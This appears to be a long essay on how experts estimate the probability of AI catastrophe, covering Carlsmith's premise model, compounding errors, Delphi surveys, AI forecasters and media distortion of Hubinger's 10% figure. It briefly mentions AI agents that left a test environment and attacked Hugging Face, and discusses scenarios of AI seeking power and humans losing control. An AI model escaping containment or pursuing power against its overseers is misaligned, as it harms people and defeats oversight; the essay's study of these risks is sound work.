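If a model's structure largely determined its result, people who used the same structure should reach similar totals. Carlsmith's six-premise argument offers a test, because Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to comment on his report and many gave their own probabilities for his premises. Several reviewers' totals fell between about 0.4% and 12%, on either side of his 5%. But the philosopher David Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, or one in five million, and that of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more than 77%.

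The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The six probabilities must have a geometric mean of about 96% to produce Soares's figure and about 8% to produce Thorstad's. A twelvefold difference on each premise is large but plausible between two philosophers. Compounded over six premises, it is enough to make them disagree about whether the subject deserves any attention.

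People who give a single overall figure differ just as widely, so the structure did not create this disagreement. It made the disagreement easier to study, because a reader can compare the two reviews premise by premise and look for evidence on the premise on which they differ most. This improves how people argue but does not show which review was closer to the truth.

The dispute over whether laboratory research on modified flu viruses could start a pandemic also produced very different estimates from the same toy model, although there is far more data on that risk than on AI catastrophe. Beard and colleagues identify the two sides as Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who opposed the research, and Ron Fouchier, who did some of it. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier concluded that such an accident would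 happen less than once in 33 billion years.

Much of the gap came from how far Fouchier assumed his laboratory's extra precautions, such as special equipment and vaccinated staff, would reduce the risk. That reduction depends heavily on whether the precautions can fail together. Suppose a laboratory has six safeguards and each lets through one accident in ten. If they fail independently, all six fail in one accident in a million. If there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all of them at once, such as a worker who hides an infection, all six fail in about one accident in a hundred. The multiplication is correct in both cases, but the second estimate is about ten thousand times higher.

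Each side's answer also matched its view of whether the research should go ahead. This doesn't prove bias, because people may base their view of the research on the risk they see in it. But a formula with two or three adjustable inputs can easily be made to give the result a person expects, so each side could have reached its expected answer without making an arithmetical mistake.

### Causes that nobody listed

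A model covers only the causes that someone thought to include. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when causes are missing. They gave participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of every hundred failures belonged on each branch.

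People who saw the full fault tree for a car put about 8% of the failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches, including the ignition. The failures on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics made the same mistake, although they know that cars have an ignition system.

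Real accidents often begin with a sequence of events that nobody included in the model. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire spread and knocked out much of a reactor's emergency cooling equipment. An engineer could have correctly estimated the failure rate of every pump and still missed this risk, because the fire disabled many pumps at once.

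A model that omits a cause of disaster can still be a useful guide to prevention, even when its estimate of the total risk is too low. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modelled the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat, and found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. They included the danger that insulation would break off during launch and hit the tiles. Thirteen years later, a piece of insulation broke off and caused the loss of *Columbia*, but it hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, and their model covered only tiles. Acting on the model to keep insulation from breaking off would still have reduced the danger to the panel.

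The list of possible causes is much less settled for AI than for a car or a spacecraft. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that models built from a selection of scenarios may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. Even in cybersecurity, where specialists have detailed catalogues of attacks, the scenarios cover only part of the risk. Loss of control over AI has no past cases to catalogue.

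However, "lower bound" is slightly too generous. A total that leaves out half the routes to disaster is too low only if the estimates for the other half are about right. If the modellers chose the most vivid scenarios and the experts judged them too likely because detailed stories are persuasive, the overestimates could cancel out the omissions or even make the total too high. An expert who gives one figure for the whole risk has at least been asked about all the routes, including those nobody has described, although the car experiment suggests that people give too little weight to what they can't see.

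### Long chains

Multiplying many moderate probabilities can also give a total that is far too low, as it did when Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chances of the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy* and blames three habits: people fail to raise the later probabilities to reflect the earlier successes, are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and overlook routes to the event that skip a stage.

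The direction of this bias depends on whether the list contains conditions for catastrophe or for avoiding it. Suppose a sceptic names six things that must go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. If a worried expert instead names six things that must go right for humanity to avoid one, and also gives each an 80% chance, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Soares has argued that the second description is the accurate one, because there are many ways to fail and few to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities does not test that claim, because people choose a description before they multiply, and here choosing the second nearly triples the estimated risk.

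Errors in the inputs also accumulate. titotal notes that when someone multiplies many estimates with independent errors, the results tend to span several orders of magnitude. The spread is smaller with only six steps. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If one attitude, such as general optimism, skews all six estimates the same way, the product is off by a factor of about 11.

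Defenders of these models can reasonably reply that a person who gives one overall figure faces the same steps without writing them down. An AI takeover requires someone to build a sufficiently capable system, the system to act against human wishes, and people to fail to stop it. An overall estimate implies some combination of probabilities for these steps, even if the expert has never worked them out. titotal, who is sceptical of extinction estimates generally, also accepts that splitting a prediction into stages is legitimate, because events that need several major steps are generally less likely than events that need one or two.

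People can also use the steps to check a holistic figure. Suppose someone feels the risk by 2070 is about 30%, but agrees with four of Carlsmith's six probabilities and disagrees only about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and whether people could stop AI that does. The four probabilities multiply to about 32%. To reach 30%, this person would have to be about 97% sure of the pessimistic answer to each of the other two questions. They might accept that, lower the 30%, or decide that Carlsmith's list leaves out an important route to catastrophe. Any of these would be progress, even if they don't trust the product as a final answer. Someone worried about the multiple-stage fallacy could do the same with the list of things that must go right.

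### Allowing for a flawed model

A careful person will not take a model's output as their own probability, because the model might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for this. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *X* only on the assumption that the argument behind it, *A*, is sound. The overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

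Suppose a model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. You think there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and if it does, you would judge the risk to be 5%. Then

P(*X*) = 0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%.

The total is about six times the model's figure, and roughly 85% of it comes from the second term, which is not modelled. Judging the risk under a flawed model to be 1% would have given a total of 0.19%, and judging it to be 20% would have given about 2.1%. The result therefore depends mainly on one person's judgement, despite the elaborate calculation behind the first term.

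Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model can leave something out, as when American weapons designers neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 and the Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had predicted. The calculation can also contain mistakes, which are common even when lives depend on it. Hospital studies suggest that about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.

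The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential paper used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of a collider producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk in the paper. The argument did contain a flaw, which came to light after the collider had been running for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival so far but ignored the anthropic shadow, the fact that no one would be left to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw did no harm, but the experts who approved the collider had not noticed it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the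 probability of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure too low for any chain of human reasoning to justify.

Models of AI catastrophe produce much larger numbers, and Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little when the probability is already moderately high. It might turn 10% into 10.001%, for example. But this assumes that flaws are rare, which few people would say about a model of AI takeover. If a model gives a 50% risk, has a 30% chance of being seriously flawed, and you would otherwise judge the risk to be 5%, your overall estimate should be 36.5%. The correction moves any estimate towards what you would believe without the model, so it can lower a very high estimate as well as raise a very low one.

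A second model can reduce this dependence on judgement if it could not be wrong for the same reason as the first. For example, two models might each give an estimate of 0.1% and have a 10% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, both are flawed only 1% of the time, and the total risk falls from 0.59% to about 0.15%. If the second is flawed in half of the cases where the first is, the total is about 0.35%. Models of AI risk are likely to be closer to the second case because their builders consult many of the same experts.

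The formula applies equally to an expert who estimates 0.1% without a model. Their reasoning might also contain a flaw, and it is harder for others to find. The expert can say that their estimate already allows for a possible flaw, and sometimes it does, but nobody else can check by how much.

### Which parts of rigour improve

Formal models improve all three parts of rigour in Beard and colleagues' framework, though by very different amounts.

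A formal model's clearest advantage over expert judgement is in how it combines information. It combines its inputs in the same way every time, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Research comparing formulas with professionals suggests that unaided people do worst at this step. But the model's rule for combining inputs can be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling these connections is laborious because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Some participants doubted that more detail was worth adding while the data remain so poor, because it can make a guess look like a measurement.

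Formal models widen the range of expertise, because a security specialist can judge one step of an attack and leave the politics to someone else. They do much less to widen the range of evidence. Tests of AI systems mostly measure what a system can do under controlled conditions, while a risk estimate depends on what people or AIs would do with those abilities in the world. The workshop report describes expert judgement as partly a way to make up for this gap. Modellers ask experts for the numbers that the tests don't provide, but the experts struggle to answer without test results or real incidents to start from.

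In principle, a formal model is easier to update than an expert's judgement. If each input is recorded with the assumption and evidence behind it, modellers can see which inputs to revisit when a more capable AI is released, whereas an expert with a single overall figure has to think the whole question through again. In practice, most models describe one method of attack and one set of defences at a single point in time, and the participants feared that the few people doing this work would not keep up.

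There are no outcomes to check a whole model against, so the workshop report recommends testing parts of it, for example by comparing its estimate of how much an AI helps a novice hacker with a randomised trial in which some novices get the AI and others don't. It also recommends running several models side by side. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but no model of AI catastrophe has a record to weight it by. Agreement on what to do may be a more realistic aim than agreement on the total risk. For example, one model might put the risk at 2% and another at 20%, while both estimate that better security at AI companies would halve it and that a second measure would cut it by a tenth. A government would then have a reason to start with security, whichever total is right.

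That reason is still only as good as the judgements behind "half" and "a tenth". The same is true of the two premises that determine most of Carlsmith's total, the credit Fouchier gave to his safeguards, and the risk that remains if a model is flawed. For these inputs, a model's user relies on expert judgement as much as someone who asks an expert directly for P(doom), but the model's user can see which judgements they are relying on.

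## What each method costs and who can use it

Someone who can see the judgements inside a model can dispute them one at a time, but collecting those judgements takes time and money. By accessibility, Beard and colleagues mostly mean how little time and money a method takes. Individual opinion is as accessible by that measure as any method could be, since an informed person can state a percentage in seconds.

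Accessibility can also mean how easily other people can understand and challenge an estimate. Almost everyone understands Hubinger's 10% at once, but a reader who doubts it cannot tell which of his premises to dispute. An estimate that takes almost no effort to produce can therefore be hard for others to check. Few people can build a Bayesian network, and a newcomer may struggle to follow one, but a specialist who thinks one input is wrong can change it and recalculate. Murray and colleagues published their cyber-risk figures despite considerable doubts about them, partly so that experts could "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

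### What five methods cost in practice

The table compares a bare opinion with four more demanding or more automated ways to estimate the risk. The last row shows what an AI forecaster replaces.

| Method | People | Time | Skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single opinion | One | Seconds or minutes | Knowledge of AI | None |
| Opinion after calibration training | One | A few hours more | No extra skill | None, with free tools |
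| Cyber-risk model, estimates for one scenario | Nine experts, plus modelers and facilitators | Weeks or months | Cybersecurity and statistical modelling | Some, besides the experts' time |
| 2026 Delphi study of 24 risks | 272 experts and a core team of five | Three rounds over three months | Experience or publications in AI risk | Funding from a bank |
| AI forecaster, one question | One user | Five minutes | Writing a precise question | $8 |
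| Team of human superforecasters, one question | Several | Weeks | A record of accurate forecasts | Thousands of dollars |

A single opinion looks free partly because the expert already has the knowledge behind it, often acquired over decades and at someone else's expense. Calibration training adds little to the cost. In the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, some volunteers took a training module that covered calibration and other skills in less than an hour. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The tournament's questions were about world events in the near future, and nobody knows whether the training would improve an estimate of extinction risk.

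### Nine experts for one cyberattack

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part. Each expert had to judge the ten risk factors in a ransomware model at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 judgements per expert. Each judgement needed several figures and a written explanation, and the experts went through the estimates twice.

If each judgement took ten minutes, one expert would spend more than eight hours on a round, and nine experts would spend about 150 hours on two rounds. Covering all nine scenarios this way would take about 1,350 hours if the others needed as many judgements. Murray and colleagues saved some work by not asking about steps where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time. They saved far more by using a language model for the other eight scenarios, with one human expert checking for implausible answers.

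The nine experts considered only how AI affects one kind of attack by one kind of gang. Four other specialists helped choose the scenarios, and an expert reviewed each model of the risk without AI. Modelling AI takeover would probably take at least as much effort.

### The 2026 Delphi study

A Delphi study is a form of structured elicitation in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest on AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

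The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable disaster, such as the global collapse of democracy.

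Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put five risks above 10%, and all 24 at 5% or more, if governments and companies instead made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Their estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell from about 17% to 9%.

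These estimates use a threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels set theirs at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many people, and did not count financial losses. That explains much of the gap between Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% and the 0.08% to 1% that the institute's median expert gave for 2030. The choice of participants may explain some of it too. Many people who answer surveys about AI risk are already worried about it, and Saeri and colleagues' experts rated the risks they specialised in. Adding up their 24 probabilities would not give an overall risk, because one disaster could count under several headings.

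Although the study is large, it is unclear which harms the 21.5% refers to. An expert could have had a pandemic, a financial crash or a surveillance state in mind for the top level of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different harms. They also kept the 24 categories broad, because finer ones would have been too much work for the participants. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot. By contrast, the nine cybersecurity experts spent weeks on one narrow scenario.

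However, Saeri and colleagues published the data and a selection of the experts' written reasons, so outsiders can see how widely answers varied and what some of the experts were thinking. Recruitment was a large part of the work. Of the 826 people the team invited through channels it could track, 163 completed the survey, or about one in five, much the same rate as in the cyber-risk project.

### Five minutes and eight dollars

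AI forecasters are far cheaper. In his 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes trying one made by the company FutureSearch, which had offered him access. He asked it how likely the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds was to halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced a probability of 7%, a written explanation and 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

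The similar answers are encouraging, but they may rely on the same evidence, and nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them is right. The cost matters more here, because at $8 a time a small charity could ask a question about AI catastrophe every week for a year for $416, or ask it in fifty different wordings to see how much the answer changed. Few groups could afford to do either with human teams.

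Checking an AI's answer can take a long time. At five minutes each, the 212 sources in this case would take almost 18 hours. But a reader can at least check them, which is impossible with a bare opinion, and can start with the main reasons. Here, those were the large number of cold viruses, the short time left to develop treatments, people's reluctance to use them for a mild illness and the difficulty of measuring a fall in infections. The explanation did not show how much each reason had lowered the probability, so a reader who replaced one of them could not calculate a new estimate.

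### Baum's trade-off and the reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued in 2020 that better analysis generally requires a larger investment. He based this on the fact that the methods Beard and colleagues rated best on quality tended to be the least accessible. He also warned that people who want a quick number can easily overlook its flaws.

Part of this pattern could come from the raters, since people who expect laborious work to be better may rate it more generously. The pattern is also based on comparing different methods, so it doesn't show how much an extra hour would improve the result once someone has chosen a method.

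Baum argued that measuring a risk is important only when the answer could change a decision, and that an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Suppose a government would require better security at AI companies if the chance of catastrophe this century were above 0.5%. If one adviser says 3% and another says 12%, there is no need to spend months building an expensive model to find out which is closer. If the threshold were 5%, the model might be worth paying for. Baum added that decision-makers are often less interested in the numbers than in what they can learn from the analysis behind them.

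In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that rigour and accessibility trade off against each other, but argued that people who study existential risk could easily improve on both. Both can be true, because a trade-off forces a choice only on people who already get as much as they can from their effort. An expert who has read about AI for ten years and then publishes a percentage with no deadline could still improve the estimate by adding one, which would take a few seconds.

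If improvements take so little effort, one would expect more experts to have made them. Part of the reason they haven't may be that audiences don't reward them. In their original review, Beard and colleagues observed that people seem to respond at least as well to overconfident results from a few "experts" as to results from a large, well-designed survey that are presented with their uncertainty. The claim that improvements take little effort is also harder to accept in detail than in general, so we need to look at how much work particular repairs take and what they achieve.

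### Cheap repairs to a single estimate

Stating the outcome and the deadline is usually the easiest way to fix an ambiguous estimate, and the expert may discover while doing it that they had no specific outcome in mind. The superforecaster who answered Alexander's question read it in two ways, and her estimates for the two readings differed by a factor of two.

Some outcomes are hard to define, however. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a researcher on the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried experts says the team wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. Even after interviewing experts, the team could not find satisfactory tests for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An individual can avoid most of this work by choosing extinction or a number of deaths as the outcome, but this leaves out some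 of the futures that people fear.

Adding a range takes an expert a few minutes. The usual method is to ask for a range that the expert is, say, 80% sure contains the truth. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues instead asked for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then asked how confident the expert was in the range. Overconfidence was about 0.6 standard deviations lower with this method, although the studies were small and the true effect could be close to zero. Murray and colleagues used the same four steps.

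A range around a probability also needs an explanation, because a one-off event such as extinction has no true probability that anyone could look up. A range for the number of ransomware gangs either contains the true number or doesn't, but "10%, with a range of 4% to 25%" could mean several things. One clear interpretation is that the expert expects their own estimate to be between 4% and 25% after another month of study.

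The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence is how well a finding is supported, rated on a five-step scale from very low to very high based on the evidence and how far it agrees. An AI expert could likewise say "10%, low confidence" to distinguish their estimate from a 10% chance of rain, which forecasters support with thousands of similar days. Without the label, readers may think the estimate is better supported than it is, because in IPCC reports a likelihood given alone generally implies high confidence.

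David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took "very likely" to mean considerably less than 90%. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentences included the numbers. An expert should therefore give a confidence label alongside a percentage, not instead of one. Carlsmith did something similar in 2021 when he called his 5% by 2070 a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate", as quoted in a comment under *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*.

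Listing reasons helps readers more than it helps the expert. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Participants' calibration improved when they wrote down a reason against their answer but not when they wrote down a reason for it, probably because people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

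Imagining the opposite result can also reduce confirmation bias. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved further apart after reading the same two studies. Telling participants to be as fair as possible made no difference. Other participants were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and their views did not move apart. After the July attack on Hugging Face, an expert worried about AI could ask how strongly, if at all, they would have counted it as evidence of safety if the agents had stayed inside their test environment. An expert who would have dismissed that result should not become much more worried because of the attack.

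An expert can also make the estimate twice and average the results. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a second person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) avoided the wait by telling people to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy by about 4%, while guessing again without these instructions hardly helped.

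An expert who estimates a probability on two different days can combine the estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Estimates of 10% and 20% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, whose geometric mean is 1 to 6, or about 14%. Averaging removes some of the day-to-day drift that Christiano described, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the expert holds on both days. If the evidence changes significantly between the two estimates, the expert should use only the second.

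The last fix is for experts to keep a dated record of every estimate and the reason for each change, so that others can check whether they respond to evidence. If Hinton kept one, readers could tell whether he had reconsidered his unchanged estimate of 10% to 20%. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament who updated often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. This doesn't show that keeping a record improves accuracy, since better forecasters may simply pay more attention.

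Each of these repairs takes at most a few hours, so Beard and colleagues are right that experts could improve their estimates with little effort. The biggest improvement would be in handling uncertainty, where individual opinion has the lowest possible mark. The measured gains in accuracy are modest and come from questions with known answers. Baum's point still applies to the other aspects of rigour, because an expert who follows all of this advice has no more evidence than before. Nine specialists who spend weeks on one attack can contribute knowledge that a single expert lacks, but their time is still expensive.

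### A vague estimate rewritten

Suppose a researcher says, "My P(doom) is about 10%." With the repairs, the same researcher might write the following. The details are invented.

> I think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2050, if governments regulate AI about as much as they do now. If I studied the question for another month, I would expect my estimate to end up between 4% and 25%, and I'm about 80% sure of that range. My confidence in the reasoning is low, because there is little direct evidence and well-informed people disagree. I'm worried mainly because several companies are trying to build a superintelligence and none has a proven way to control one. The best reason to think my estimate is too high is that developers may find and fix dangerous behaviour in weaker systems first. The 10% is the average of 7% and 14%, which I wrote down three weeks apart,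 and I have not adjusted it for other people's views. In January I said 5%. I raised it after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. (7 October 2026)

Readers can now compare, combine and question the estimate in ways that the short version did not allow. Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, the estimate implies a risk of about 0.44% a year, less than half the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's 10% within a decade. Someone combining several experts' opinions knows that this one is an independent impression. A critic who thinks the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about superintelligence can ask why it should have doubled the estimate.

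The critic still cannot calculate what the estimate would be if developers were certain to fix dangerous behaviour in time, because the researcher hasn't stated how much of the 10% depends on developers failing to do so. To work that out, the researcher would have to split the risk into steps and estimate the probability of each. This might take another hour and would produce a small formal model.

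The rewritten estimate is also more than 150 words long, and most people who repeat it will shorten it. The outcome and the deadline should therefore be in the same sentence as the percentage, where they are hardest to leave out.

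## How individual estimates are used in public debate and policy

Hubinger stated his estimate in two short sentences, with a percentage, an outcome and a deadline. People who repeated it still changed the percentage and the deadline, and attributed the estimate to someone else.

### What happened to Hubinger's 10%

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. Hubinger replied the next day with his own numerical estimate, which covered the period to roughly 2036. His post opened with "Jacob is correct here" and had more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

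Some writers confused Hubinger's ten-year deadline with 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later described it as a chance of more than 10% that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses both "within the next decade" and "within the decade", and a reader could take the second to mean 2030. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than twice the yearly risk that Hubinger's deadline implies.

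L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, attributed the estimate to Coxon and wrote that he was convinced of it. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, also attributes the estimate to Coxon and gets the deadline wrong, although the article itself credits Hubinger and gives his deadline. A reader who saw only the headline would think the estimate came from someone who had quit after training models, rather than from Hubinger, who stayed and works on controlling them.

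Other changes were smaller. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" and said the risk applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. If Hubinger had meant that, and thought there was an even chance of working safeguards, his overall estimate would have been only 5%. Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which would also cover one in a billion. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) turned one man's public statement into a report that some experts "privately fear a double-digit risk". Coxon had described colleagues who voiced their fear in private, but he had not put a figure on it. McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reworded a belief about AI as a property of AI in its title.

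These examples can't show how common such errors were. Plenty of coverage was accurate, and the Financial Express warned readers that the figure was not Anthropic's.

Nobody has measured why this post spread so far. Harford wonders whether the cause was the timing, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, or the cheerful exclamation mark after "kill all humans". The form of the estimate probably helped. It fits in a headline and anyone can repeat it, whereas explaining Carlsmith's estimate properly means going through six premises. A percentage also looks like the result of a calculation. Most of the probabilities people see come from an established method, so they tend to trust a number more than a description in words, even when the number is a guess. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the speaker's reputation stands in for the missing data.

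People can interpret an estimate very differently even when it is reported accurately. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate was no more than about a thousandth of that. They think experts are putting precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from those numbers.

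### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor tell the story about Khan in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to the forecasts as research or as a guide for companies. They argue that officials who limit what people may do owe them an explanation that a reasonable person could accept. The duty is greater when a policy is expensive and some people bear more of the cost than others. For example, if a government forbade companies to release AI models that anyone can download and modify, a company that stood to lose from the ban could fairly ask why the government believes the risk is 10% and not 0.01%.

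The government could answer by pointing to similar past cases, to a theory or to somebody's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Someone forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro had a much wider choice of past cases, including failed negotiations, countries that had left international agreements and forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

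titotal considers the most direct alternative, which is to count the deaths AI has caused so far and extend the trend. There are too few to establish a trend, and the answer would probably be a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems when the worry is about future ones. The eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts also supports Narayanan and Kapoor here, because the two groups never agreed on which past cases to start from.

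A theory can sometimes take the place of past cases in estimating a risk. No asteroid has ended a human civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help researchers calculate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to destroy agriculture. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Several forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far less reliable than the physics of asteroids. The assumption also doesn't help to estimate whether people would keep control of AGI. Formal models such as Carlsmith's don't provide the missing theory, because their main inputs are judgements.

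Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their judgement of rare risks is reliable. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the first forecaster could be expected to have the better Brier score. The figure is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely.

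Those numbers greatly exaggerate the difficulty, because someone could ignore the total score, look only at the events the second forecaster put at 1%, and notice that they happened half as often as predicted. But this would still take around 3,000 such events, or 300,000 forecasts altogether, and no person has made that many.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably make the danger worse. They would still let forecasts inform policy on other questions, such as how AI will affect jobs, where forecasters can build a track record.

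### The replies

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too poorly supported to justify costly laws. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this point when it dismisses their essay as a failure to understand Bayesian reasoning. Other critics have replied better by asking what a government should do without such estimates.

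Government inaction is also a policy decision. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the blog where it first appeared, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. He was happy to look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

In a footnote to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That determines who has to argue first, but it doesn't show that leaving AI unrestricted is safer. The principle behind it can also support restrictions. If AI companies are exposing everyone to a 10% chance of death, the people exposed can also demand an explanation that a reasonable person could accept, and saying that the 10% is only a guess doesn't provide one.

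Another reply is that using words instead of numbers is worse. Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an earlier post about unique events in general. Suppose experts tell a space agency that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. The phrase could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and the agency might plan differently for each. It also covers much less likely events, such as landing on Pluto or reaching another galaxy by then. AI companies' own reports have the same problem. In August 2026, according to International Business Times, Anthropic described the risk that AI doing automated research would lead to catastrophic harm as "low", which could mean one in twenty or one in twenty thousand. It added that it was less confident in this assessment than before.

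Alexander also answers the charge that a percentage implies more knowledge than the speaker has. The chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin that you know is biased but not in which direction. The percentage is only how likely the outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. This defence of Hubinger's number works well in a conversation with Hubinger, but less well for the millions of people who saw the number on a screen and couldn't ask anyone about the evidence.

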